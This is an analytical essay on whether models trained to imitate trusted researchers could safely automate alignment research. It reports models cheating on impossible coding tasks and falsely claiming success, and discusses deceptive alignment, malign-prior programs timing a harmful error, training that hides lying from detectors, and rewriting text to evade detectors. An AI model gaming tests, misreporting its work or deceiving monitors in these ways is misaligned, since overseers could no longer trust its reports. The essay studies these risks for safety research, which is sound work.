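Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), discusses a more direct route to an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Developers might train a model on enough work by one such expert, whom Carlsmith calls Bob, that they trust it to act like Bob even on work they can't evaluate. Carlsmith thinks it is a very open question whether this is possible with the data available and without access to Bob's thoughts, but expects that experiments could help answer it.

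Comparing the imitator's predictions with Bob's new papers could reveal errors that no reader would notice, but Bob writes slowly. Suppose 1% of the imitator's papers contain sabotage that Bob would never commit. Even if we could compare its predictions with those of an exact copy of Bob, reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 against the imitator would take about 690 of Bob's papers, or 69 years at ten papers a year. People would therefore have to judge much of the imitator's research by reading it.

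### Why reading the research may not be enough

Carlsmith distinguishes evidence about a piece of work from evidence about the process that produced it. A manager who reads an employee's code may catch honest mistakes but miss bugs that the employee has deliberately hidden. The review can still work if the manager has good reason to think the employee is honest. People often have good evidence that a colleague is honest but less evidence that an AI is, so they have to rely more on reviewing the AI's work.

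The amount of assurance depends on the kind of research. Some work aims to raise a number, such as a test score, and anyone can see whether it rose. In physics or biology, experiments and mathematics help to settle disagreements. When people have to judge what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and long-range forecasting, they can only think and argue about it. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating experimental alignment research, and would use that automated research to develop better ways of checking conceptual research.

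In a LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, one commenter thought that making AI more capable might be easier to automate than making it safe. Revenue and other objective measures eventually show whether a system is more capable, and developers who fail can try again. Alignment depends on human judgement that may be faulty, and a failure may be permanent.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that even experimental alignment research is full of judgements that people tend to get wrong. Researchers can't safely give a powerful system a real chance to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and decide how much it shows. The paper concludes that automated research could lead people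 to trust a dangerous AI even if no AI deliberately sabotaged the work.

Human researchers face this problem too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to find. Training on human approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss, although this matters less for a pure imitator, which isn't trained on approval. An AI may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. For example, it might put a test for deceptive behaviour in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. And it can produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.

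Later research can spread an error. If an AI invents a flawed measure of safety, any work other AIs do to improve scores on it inherits the flaw. Science often corrects such mistakes eventually. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. But developers who wrongly conclude that an AI is safe may release it long before anyone finds the error.

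### A subtly wrong argument

Suppose an emulated researcher writes a 60-page report on a training method meant to stop models from lying. The experiment starts with a model that developers have taught to lie. After the new training, the model tells no lies in 2,000 test conversations, and a detector that reads its internal activity finds no sign of deception. The report's numbers are all correct, and it concludes that the method removes lying.

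The method penalised the model whenever a very similar detector went off, so the model may have learned to lie in a way that such detectors miss. The clean result from the detector is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems.

To catch this, a reviewer would have to know that the two detectors are related, which may be clear only from the code. They would also need to know why that matters. Carlsmith cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and others, who trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning and found that this hid its cheating without removing it. A reviewer who knew both facts could ask for a test with a very different detector, which would require a new experiment because careful reading could not supply the result.

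The 2,000 conversations need checking too. The reviewer would have to know whether the model could have recognized the test from anything in them, such as a file name. A model that lies once in 10,000 conversations would have an 82% chance of telling no lies in 2,000. The reviewer would also have to judge whether a model that people taught to lie resembles one that started lying for its own reasons, and experts might disagree about that.

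Bob might have made the same mistake, in which case the report accurately imitates bad research. But suppose Bob always repeats such tests with a different kind of detector, and the imitator skips this step in one report out of 50. This error is an omission, as with the predicted overseer who never objects. Nothing in the report would look wrong, because researchers don't usually list the experiments they didn't run.

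The error becomes harder to see when people combine many reports. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next AI is safe, but share an assumption nobody has noticed. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI is deceptive, and that each study would clear a deceptive AI half of the time and an honest one every time. If the studies are independent, ten favourable results reduce the chance of deception to about 0.02%. If they share a flaw that makes them all give the same result, the chance is still 11%. A reviewer who checked each paper separately could find no mistakes and still be far too confident.

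### What a computer-checked proof can settle

A computer-checked proof avoids some of these difficulties. A program checks that each step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps, so an invalid proof should fail even if no human could find the error. The check is the same whether Bob, a poor imitation of Bob or a hostile AI wrote the proof.

People still have to decide what to prove. Suppose the emulated researcher proves that a model trained with the new method will lie in at most one in a million conversations of a certain kind. The reviewer doesn't have to read the proof, but must check that the theorem means what it seems to mean. The formal definition of a lie might leave out misleading true statements, and the conversations might differ from those the model will have with real users. If the definition counts only what a lie detector flags, the theorem could be true and still be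 almost no evidence that the model is honest.

Checking a short theorem and its definitions is much easier than checking a 60-page argument. But Hubinger and colleagues doubt that proofs will solve the general problem, because people don't know how to formally verify most of what they want from a powerful AI. They also warn that the checking system may have weaknesses, and that a hostile AI's output may be dangerous to read even if it includes a valid proof.

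### Doing vast amounts of work

Emulated researchers are appealing because they could do so much work. If developers could run an exact simulation of Bob's mind at a million times normal speed, the simulation could spend the equivalent of a million years thinking about alignment in one year. A model trained to imitate Bob might offer something similar without simulating his brain.

Yudkowsky objected that nobody will have such an accurate copy in time, and that imperfect copies will kill people if scaled up to vast amounts of work. With enough scaling, even an exact copy would break, because the person it copies would break under the same treatment, but Yudkowsky expected imperfect copying to cause failure well before that.

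Part of this objection is hard to answer, because small errors build up over many calls, as they do in imitative amplification, and nobody has data on what a person would conclude after a thousand years of thought. Hubinger agreed that scaling up a model would be unsafe if people knew only that it behaved like Bob, but hoped to find a type of model that really aims to imitate Bob and does so safely. That requires evidence about how the model works as well as what it writes.

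Keeping each task short can reduce the danger, because people can then compare the result with what a real researcher would do. Hubinger and colleagues suggest splitting a problem into many small requests and running them separately. They warn against letting the model build on its own results. A year's worth of research that appears overnight is less likely to be human work than research that took a year, so the model becomes more likely to predict an AI author. This restriction rules out most versions of amplification.

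Each separate run is another chance for the model to predict a hostile AI. Somebody also has to combine the results, and Bowkis and colleagues note that existing methods for dividing up work don't handle shared uncertainty like that in the ten-paper example.

Cross-checking can help with errors that differ between runs. Hubinger and colleagues mention running similar requests and taking the majority answer, but this works only if a single hostile answer can do no harm. Copies of one model are also likely to share blind spots. People can't always make up for this by having AIs help them check the work. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could judge new research in string theory, even if AIs divided the task into small parts and debated the difficult points.

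Comparing AIs with real researchers provides more direct evidence. Carlsmith suggests withholding recent results from an AI's training data, then testing whether people from outside the field can use the AI to reach the same results. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether people who missed them at first can find them with AI help. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI agents the notes and code from a finished project, then comparing how the agents continue the work with how people continued it.

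These tests can show how often review fails, which ordinary review cannot do because nobody knows how many mistakes it missed. However, planted mistakes may be easier to find than an imitator's own. Tests on finished projects also cover only problems that people have already solved, whereas emulation is meant to solve new ones.

### How close current models come

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its researchers still rarely used agents for high-level planning.

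OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents finish the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates varied widely by type of work. The table's figures for answering technical questions and for building training and evaluation environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article about the report.

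| Type of work | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

The low rate for building environments is discouraging for alignment research, which depends heavily on good tests. The overall improvement may be partly due to changes in which tasks researchers gave the agents.

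OpenAI's staff still considered themselves better than AI at choosing research directions and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Those who worked on safety and later stages of training said people had come up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the company's recent models. Some who worked on pretraining had developed ideas with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Another was not at all sure people would remain better judges of ideas for long.

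TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If the people or systems estimating success miss some of these mistakes, the true success rates are lower than the estimates.

TechRadar also gives success rates for broader categories of work. Between August and October, agents completed 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical ones, but only 43% of those that involved building research infrastructure. They still struggle to judge research, plan experiments and produce reliable results. Weak planning is a particular concern for alignment research, since the report on lying went wrong when its author left out an experiment.

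According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), a Spanish-language news article, some OpenAI researchers said that agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that people must review closely before scaling it up. Yet in an internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the company's latest internal model to working with both a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model.

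These results measure research ability and are weak evidence of fidelity to a human researcher. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning as well as imitation, so a model can improve at research while becoming less like any person. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a model trained this way might still predict people under particular conditions, especially with a KL penalty, but might also do something else. They noted that models trained this way often settle on one approach that earns a high reward and stop producing others that are equally good.

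Some of the resulting behaviour is clearly unlike a careful researcher's. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests of two models from earlier in 2026. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

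## Whether a capable imitator would err where it does most harm

An imitator's rare errors matter much more if they fall on the decisions where an error does the most damage. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2018 critique distinguished two kinds of unnoticed error, harmful plans disguised as harmless ones and the small imperfections that even a very good copy has. Suppose the system copies Christiano, who would not disguise a harmful plan. A faithful copy will still get small things wrong, but only a gross failure of imitation would make it start scheming. The commenter thought disguised plans were well worth worrying about, but was not convinced that small imperfections were.

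Suppose a hidden backdoor requires five particular lines of a program to be wrong in ways that fit together. If an imitator makes each of these mistakes by accident once in 1,000 programs, independently, it will make all five in one program in a quadrillion. If it produced such backdoors much more often, something in it would have to be coordinating the mistakes. Some harms need only one mistake, since a single wrong character can open a security hole, but accidental mistakes are not especially likely to occur where they would do the most harm.

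However, "faithful" usually describes an imitator's average performance. An imitator could plant a backdoor in one program in a million, a serious failure, and its average loss would barely rise. A low average loss therefore doesn't rule out disguised plans. How likely they are depends on whether training could produce an imitator that contains something with aims of its own.

In their November 2025 *AI Magazine* paper, Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that a capable imitator could make errors where they do the most harm. The most important ones for unnoticed errors come from David Krueger, from Christiano, and from Hubinger and co-authors.

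### A planner without the human's limits

Krueger, a machine learning researcher, set out the worry in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). Suppose a developer trains a flexible model, biased toward simple explanations, to copy human decisions. The model should learn something close to the process behind those decisions, which involves planning, but it probably won't learn that process exactly. For example, a person might plan only for a limited period, while the model learns to plan without a time limit. A planner with no time limit would probably have instrumental goals, aims that help with almost any other aim, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown.

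A shop manager might order stock to maximise profit over the next month. "Maximise profit" is a shorter rule than "maximise profit over the next month", and in an ordinary week the two may lead to the same order. They lead to different choices when an action, such as buying the only supplier, pays off only after years.

Krueger was very unsure how much this matters. The model's mistakes might be fairly harmless, and developers might be able to restrict the model to solutions that don't involve planning.

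Jessica Taylor replied that a distinguisher should catch the obvious cases. If the human could violently take control of an AI lab but never does so in the training data, even a simple distinguisher could tell that this person probably wouldn't do it in a new situation either, so it would detect an imitator that did. For subtler ways of taking control, Taylor suggested giving the distinguisher access to the imitator's internal states. It should then be able to notice a harmful plan, because noticing one is no harder than coming up with it. This is the weakest step in the reply, since some things are easier to hide than to find, and the distinguisher has no human internal states to compare with the imitator's.

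Krueger answered that probably nobody will have such an ideal distinguisher in time. The worry was about what might go wrong if people built imitators in the coming decades. It rested on the intuition that a preference for simplicity favours something like a planning process over a long list of memorised responses.

Another commenter raised a stronger objection. A learner that tests every hypothesis against the data would also test the hypothesis that the human is a superhuman planner with some goal. For most goals, such a planner would take over the world or do something similarly drastic. The human has done nothing like that, so the learner would reject the hypothesis at once, whatever the goal. It might still believe that the human plans in an ordinary way towards a slightly different goal, but that mistake is much less dangerous.

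Krueger called this a very good argument, but pictured a neural network learning in a different order. It might first explain the human's decisions as general planning and only later add the human's limits and shortcuts, with a dangerous period in between. A network that only predicts recorded decisions can do little harm during that period, so the danger lies mainly in using the network too early, or in subjects where the data never correct this mistake.

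Cohen and Hutter make a similar objection. A model has to explain the whole dataset, and an explanation in which people act like humans in most situations but plan optimally in a few special ones would be cumbersome. No human has ever planned optimally, in the sense of taking over the world just to be sure of success. Even someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from such a planner. An advanced learning algorithm will probably make any small change to an explanation that would help it fit the data better.

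This works well against any planner that would have behaved differently somewhere in the data, but less well against one that lacks a limit humans have, if that limit has never yet affected behavior. For example, a shop manager with boundless ambition but ordinary powers can't buy up the supplier, and so may order the same stock as a manager with modest ambitions. More data should help, because people leave plenty of other evidence about how far ahead they look, such as how much they save. But it will help least with situations that no human has been in.

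### A hypothesis that waits for the right moment

Christiano's 2016 argument is about Solomonoff induction, which gives shorter programs more weight. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in some of those. According to Mark Xu's summary, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, many programs will contain agents with preferences, and these agents will try to influence the predictions. They could make their universe output an exact copy of the data that someone elsewhere is trying to predict. The program that contains them would then predict a human perfectly, for years if necessary, until the agents inserted a well-timed mistake. That mistake might lead people to build an AI that serves the agents' interests.

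Christiano thought this was only possibly true of the AI systems people will actually build. If it is, though, tests run before the chosen moment would miss the problem.

Much of the dispute is about how long the hostile programs would have to be. A program that describes our world must specify the world's laws and where in it the data come from, such as one particular camera. Christiano thought specifying the location took enough bits that a hostile program could be shorter. Cohen and Hutter call this a mistake, because the beings must also pick out the right location when they choose which data to copy. They add that every hostile program has a simpler rival. If the beings copy data from a random world that is important and easy to exploit, a program could pick data from such a world directly and leave out the beings.

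Christiano answered an earlier version of this objection in 2021. He argued that reading out the data on a particular hard drive on Earth would be awkward for a simple program, but a civilisation that wanted attention could put its message wherever a simple rule would look, such as in the highest-energy events in its universe. Cohen replied that the civilisation couldn't know which rule applied. In his example, there are 80 output instructions with three possible forms each, so guessing them all correctly takes the equivalent of about 127 bits of program length. Christiano thought the civilisation could ignore most of the possibilities, because most would give it no influence, and prepare for many of the others at once. They did not resolve the disagreement.

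A difference of a few bits in program length greatly changes how often the imitator follows the hostile programs. If they need 20 bits more than the honest ones, they hold about a millionth of the weight, and at the moment they choose, the imitator will follow them about one time in a million. If they need 20 bits fewer, it will follow them almost every time. Nobody can come close to calculating the lengths precisely enough to tell which is the case.

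*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) explains why a former sceptic came to take the argument more seriously. Solomonoff induction does not assume that a computer inside the world is running it. Without that assumption, its data might equally come from inside a star or from a dust cloud, so specifying that they come from a decision-maker's sensors takes extra bits. Hostile beings would only bother to simulate decision-makers, so their programs do not need most of those bits.

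The author still doubted that the argument causes trouble in practice, because so much must be true of the beings and their universe. The universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have enough computing power for a great many simulations. The beings must also care a lot about influencing universes they will never see. Each important moment that passes without interference is also evidence against such beings, although this evidence builds up slowly.

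Commenters disagreed about whether a mathematical limit on errors solves the problem. Over all the data it ever sees, a predictor like this can have a total loss that exceeds any efficient rival's by at most the rival's length in bits. One commenter found this reassuring, but another replied that a hostile program could predict accurately for any length of time and then make the one false prediction that served its goals. The second commenter seems right that the limit doesn't control timing. If an honest model of a person is a million bits long, the limit allows a million bits of excess loss. A false prediction that gives the truth a 1 in 1,000 chance adds only about 10 bits, so the limit allows about 100,000 such predictions.

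Real systems differ from this ideal in ways that could matter for either side. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that beings inside a program can't run the full method or exactly simulate anyone who does. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes a more realistic version for neural networks, in which a network might learn a simple final goal that good predictions help it achieve, then stop making them once it expects no further penalty for errors.

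### A model that imitates to get through training

Hubinger and four co-authors described a similar possibility in 2019 and called it deceptive alignment. In their scenario, a neural network comes to contain an agent with its own goal, and this agent understands that training will change its parameters if it imitates badly. To protect its goal, the agent imitates well during training, so its loss is as low as an honest imitator's. It acts on the goal once the developer puts the model to use.

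Cohen and Hutter note that the 2019 paper claimed only that this could happen, and that its examples involve reinforcement learning. Hubinger thinks the argument applies to any kind of machine learning. Cohen and Hutter wrote out a version of the argument for imitators and found two faults in it.

To err where it does most harm, the agent needs to believe that it is part of a program on Earth whose outputs have lasting effects. But it exists only because it helps to predict the next human action, and nothing that happens after that prediction affects its success. The simpler belief that its choices affect only one short computation would serve it just as well. The agent may know a great deal about the outside world, because it needs this knowledge to predict people, but it has never observed any effect of its own choices there. A model that includes such effects therefore needs extra parts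 that no past data support.

The other question is whether the agent could protect itself. Another part of the network must work out what the human would do. During training, the agent's only useful contribution is to approve that part's answer every time. As Cohen and Hutter put it, "A rock could do that," so training should replace the agent with a constant "yes" or repurpose its parameters for something more useful, such as spotting exceptions. The agent can't prevent this by choosing its outputs cleverly, because its only real choice is whether to approve.

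The agent and the imitating part might share parameters, which complicates the argument. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to name the subject of a picture and the performer of a piece of music. If training continues with pictures alone, its skill at music fades. In the same way, they expect that if the network always decides to imitate, its ability to make that decision will fade. They say this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how developers build the network.

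The objection about beliefs is harder to apply to a model that learns from today's internet, which is full of descriptions of how companies train and release language models. A good predictor of that text has to represent the process. But it need not represent its own outputs as affecting the process, and ordinary prediction doesn't reward it for doing so. Reinforcement learning can, because it scores a system on the consequences of its actions.

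This limits what Cohen and Hutter's paper shows about present systems. They recommend that regulators treat imitators differently from agents that plan over long periods. But *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* describes the leading language models as reinforcement learners kept close to a predictive base model. *Foom & Doom 2* agrees that pretraining is safer than reinforcement learning, and warns that many reasons to feel good about current models have been getting weaker.

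The other three arguments that Cohen and Hutter answer are less closely tied to unnoticed errors. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that a part of a predictor that directs the predictor's attention might seize resources to predict better. They reply that such a part would have no reason to think it could affect the outside world. Gwern Branwen suggested in 2022 that a text imitator might take itself to be a character in a story about an AI takeover. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author could not write a working takeover plan, so an imitator of that author would not write one either. In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that anything able to simulate a human planner must itself be able to plan, and they answer that working out a plan is different from carrying it out.

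### How far the simple argument reaches

Cohen and Hutter argue simply that an imitator that took total control and then allowed human extinction would obviously be a poor copy. They conclude that anyone who argues otherwise must justify every step with great care.

A member of the Effective Altruism Forum posted a link to Cohen and Hutter's preprint in April 2024. A commenter called Matthew accepted their conclusion but found the reasoning weak. Matthew argued that no human has ever controlled humanity because no human has been able to, so the lack of examples is no evidence about who would if they could. Matthew thought some people certainly would, and expected imitators to be safe mainly because they wouldn't be that powerful.

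Another forum member replied that human wants level off, so someone who had just received $10 million would do better to invest it than to take great risks for $10 trillion. They added that a good imitator would share this attitude and gain power gradually, as people do. Matthew agreed about the risks but guessed that more than 10% of people would take the $10 trillion without broad consent if they could simply have it.

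Matthew's objection seriously weakens half of the simple argument, because it means we have no data on what people do with unlimited power. The other half mostly holds, since even a tyrant would usually want some subjects, and Matthew was also fairly confident that most people would not choose extinction. But this gives little reassurance about outcomes short of extinction.

Relying on imitators being weak is also risky. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that imitation alone might take an imitator beyond human ability, although Hubinger and colleagues saw no reason to expect a pure imitator to exceed the people it learned from.

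The simple argument applies even less to small departures that each look human. Suppose a research funder uses an imitator of a trusted reviewer. The reviewer approves half of all borderline proposals on detecting deception in AI systems, and the imitator approves 45%. The reviewer might well have made any one of the imitator's rejections. Even if the funder could compare the imitator with an exact copy of the reviewer, it would need about 1,400 such proposals to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 that something was wrong. At 200 proposals a year, this would take seven years, and by then about 70 fewer projects would have been funded. Someone would also have to think of checking this kind of proposal separately. If the missing research would have exposed a dangerous system, the harm would come later, through other people's decisions, without the imitator ever taking control of anything.

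Cohen and Hutter don't claim to rule this out, since their subject is extinction caused by an imitator that has gained total control. Accidental biases would also tend to cancel out, with too few approvals of one kind of project and too many of another. They would add up to something much worse only if many of them were in the same direction. The simple argument gives little reason to think they wouldn't be, so most of the reassurance has to come from the replies to Krueger, Christiano and Hubinger, which deal with things that might push the biases in one direction.

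### Why restraint may be harder to copy than competence

Errors could also tend to be harmful without any hidden agent, because training corrects some kinds of error better than others. Nate Soares of MIRI made the strongest case for this in an exchange with Holden Karnofsky, who wrote it up in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023).

They imagined a language model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 that first learns to predict text. Very little reinforcement learning, perhaps ten episodes, then steers it towards acting exactly like an alignment researcher named Alice. Karnofsky chose this set-up because it seemed about as safe as such training could be, and both agreed that a fully faithful copy of Alice would be safe.

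Soares thought the copy would learn Alice's competence long before it learned her restraint. To predict what she does at the frontier of research, the model must pick up habits such as removing obstacles, keeping options open and asking what she is really trying to achieve. People do these things constantly, so the data are full of examples. Restraint shows up in the data far less often. If Alice secretly wanted to fill the world with paperclips, she still wouldn't murder strangers for their money, because that would be a poor way to get paperclips. A model can therefore be wrong about her deepest aims and still predict nearly everything she does.

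Training could reward a model far more for matching Alice's competence than for matching her restraint. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model without her planning habits has an extra loss of 0.5 nats on one page in ten, and a model without her restraint has an extra loss of 5 nats on one page in a million, where she faces a real temptation. The average extra loss is 0.05 nats per page for missing competence and 0.000005 for missing restraint, so fixing the competence reduces the average loss 10,000 times as much.

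The difference would get worse after training. Original research takes the model into situations unlike anything in its data, where everything it has learned may be slightly off. If its planning is off, it makes no progress, notices this and tries something else, but if its restraint is off, it sees no sign of failure. Restraint also gets in the way of most goals, so a model that looks hard for ways to succeed will tend to find gaps in its restraint. Soares was about 85% confident in this overall picture.

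Karnofsky found it plausible but much less likely. The restraint only requires not doing obviously terrible things, which a realistic amount of training might achieve. Karnofsky also doubted that useful research requires a model to rethink its aims so deeply. If research doesn't require this, the model may never get far enough from familiar situations for its restraint to fail.

Human writing also contains more evidence of restraint than Alice's own life does, such as people explaining why they refused a bribe or condemning others for abusing power. A model that treated Alice as a patient schemer would predict her private reasoning badly, if any of it were in the data. Soares partly answered this by suggesting that the model might treat her as somewhat inconsistent, do some slightly bad philosophy about what she would want if she were consistent, and conclude that she is selfish at heart.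 He called this example blatant and implausible, but thought it illustrated the kind of error to expect.

A later commenter on the exchange doubted that even an accurate copy of a human would be safe, because plenty of people would abuse unlimited power. The commenter was not sure that an imitator could be accurate enough to be useful without being so accurate that it was unsafe.

Karnofsky proposed that Soares should change his mind if an AI became the main contributor to alignment papers that seriously address the problem, while still seeming silly in other ways and showing few signs of rethinking its goals. Karnofsky would move towards Soares's view if AI was often the lead author of interesting scientific papers but produced nothing comparable in alignment. Neither result would be a clean test of imitation today, because developers now train their research models heavily on outcomes.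 Soares and Karnofsky both expected this sort of training to teach a model to avoid only the misbehaviour its overseers can catch.

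## What people notice when a machine imitates a person

Experiments can partly show how much overseers can catch. Many researchers have tested whether people can tell a machine from a person, though not to evaluate the safety proposals above. Most used ordinary language models, which developers also train by reinforcement learning, and told the models to act like a person. These models imitate people less closely than the proposals assume, but the experiments still give some idea of how much a reviewer can miss and how much of that a comparison with real human data can reveal.

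### Turing tests

In the game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the results of running this game with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from an online recruitment site. Conversations lasted up to five minutes, and the median game had eight messages. Some models also received a "persona" prompt, which told them to write like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. After 1,023 games, the researchers repeated the test with 205 new participants, who played 396 games of 15 minutes each.

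| Machine | Judges took it for the human (5 minutes) | Judges took it for the human (15 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

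The models with a persona prompt passed by the usual standard, because judges could not reliably pick out the human. But judges would choose an exact copy of a person half of the time, and they chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games, so it differed from real people in a consistent way. Anyone who knew this could have been right in 73% of games by choosing the witness who seemed less human. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave. Some chose ELIZA because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude.

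Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about things like opinions, feelings and humour in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their most common reasons for a verdict were the witness's writing style (27%) and the flow of the conversation (23%). Questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst, perhaps because models are trained on so much text about both. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions. Few tried either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. If these tactics do work, a likely reason is that they put the model in situations its training didn't cover.

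More time did not help judges much. Llama imitated people as well in 15-minute conversations as in five-minute ones, and *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which used online group discussions, found no significant effect of conversation length. Using a less widely spoken language did not help much either. In 36 Finnish games described in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. Speech is harder to fake. Human judges in *Human or Machine?* (2026) classified about 73% of spoken dialogues correctly, while nine AI models given the same judging task averaged 45%.

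Software does better than people at telling humans from machines in written conversations. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) had programs pick the human in 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games. The original judges had been right about 55% of these pairs. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in text, was right about 89%, and the language model Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 78%.

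The persona prompt cut Opus's accuracy from 96% to 59% and the human judges' from 69% to 40%, but made little difference to GPTZero's. GPTZero was right only 59% of the time about ELIZA, whose writing is nothing like a modern model's, while Opus identified ELIZA every time. Opus and GPTZero are both newer than the models they judged and may have learned from those models' outputs, so they might do worse at detecting current models.

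### Readers and detectors

Most readers can't recognise machine writing in longer texts either. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether an AI had written a self-description, and were right 50–52% of the time. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news items from 1,054 people and also found no reliable ability to tell machine writing from human writing. Only about 2% of the items came from human writers, which weakens that result.

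Knowing the subject doesn't seem to help much. A review of such studies, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), includes one in which 63 university lecturers read academic texts and correctly identified 57% of the machine-written ones and 64% of the human-written ones.

Experience with machine writing can make people much better at detecting it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine people to read magazine and newspaper articles, half of them machine-written. The four who rarely or never used language models for writing flagged 57% of the machine articles and about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The other five, who often used language models for writing, caught 93% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones.

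These five eventually read 300 articles in total, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. A model had paraphrased some of the articles and written others under instructions to avoid the clues these readers relied on. The readers mentioned vocabulary, such as frequent use of "testament" and "crucial", in 53% of their explanations, and sentence structure in 36%. They also noticed subtler clues, such as quotations from different people that all sounded alike.

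One of the five readers did much worse when the articles came from a newer model, OpenAI's o1-pro. This reader took slang and contractions as signs of a human author, and caught only 17% of that model's ordinary articles and none of its disguised ones. The majority vote was still correct on every disguised article, because the other readers looked for different things. Majority voting needs this kind of independence, which copies of a single model may lack.

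Jones and Bergen, by contrast, found that people who often used chatbots were no better at the Turing test. The two results may be compatible, because chatting with a model is different from editing its prose, and a few short messages in an assumed style contain much less evidence than an article. Russell and colleagues also chose most of their five experts because they had backgrounds similar to that of one reader who had done very well, so the group can't show how common the skill is.

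People can learn, at least in part, to tell AI-generated text from human text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people improved when they were told after each text whether they had been right. People who got no feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident. A reviewer who checks an imitator's work usually gets no feedback either, because nobody tells them about the errors they missed.

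The best detection software is now very accurate on ordinary machine text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested detectors on about 36,000 documents. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model, each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Out of 9,687 English documents written by humans, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini wrongly flagged one.

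The same researchers also tested whether models could identify who came up with a text's ideas, regardless of who wrote the words. When people retold a model's story ideas in their own words, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as an AI's 98% of the time, but Gemini 4 Argon did so only 30% of the time. A reviewer using Gemini 4 Argon would have concluded that people had come up with most of these stories as well as written them.

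Detectors also give conflicting results. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles. Of the 500 that Pangram labelled as AI-written, GPTZero labelled 108 as human. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), a commercial tool that rewrites text to avoid detection brought Pangram's average scores close to zero. The correlation between the two detectors' scores on texts from 2023 to 2025 fell from 0.74 to 0.19. Like training against a distinguisher, such rewriting can remove the signs a detector uses without making the text match what a particular person would write.

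### Copies of one particular person

The safety proposals need to copy a particular trusted person, which is harder than seeming human. For *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built several imitations of one volunteer from ten years of private messages. Judges ranked the volunteer's real reply to a question and the imitations' replies by how likely each was to be real. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, ranked one of the imitations above the real replies. Seven people who had known the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real replies first most often.

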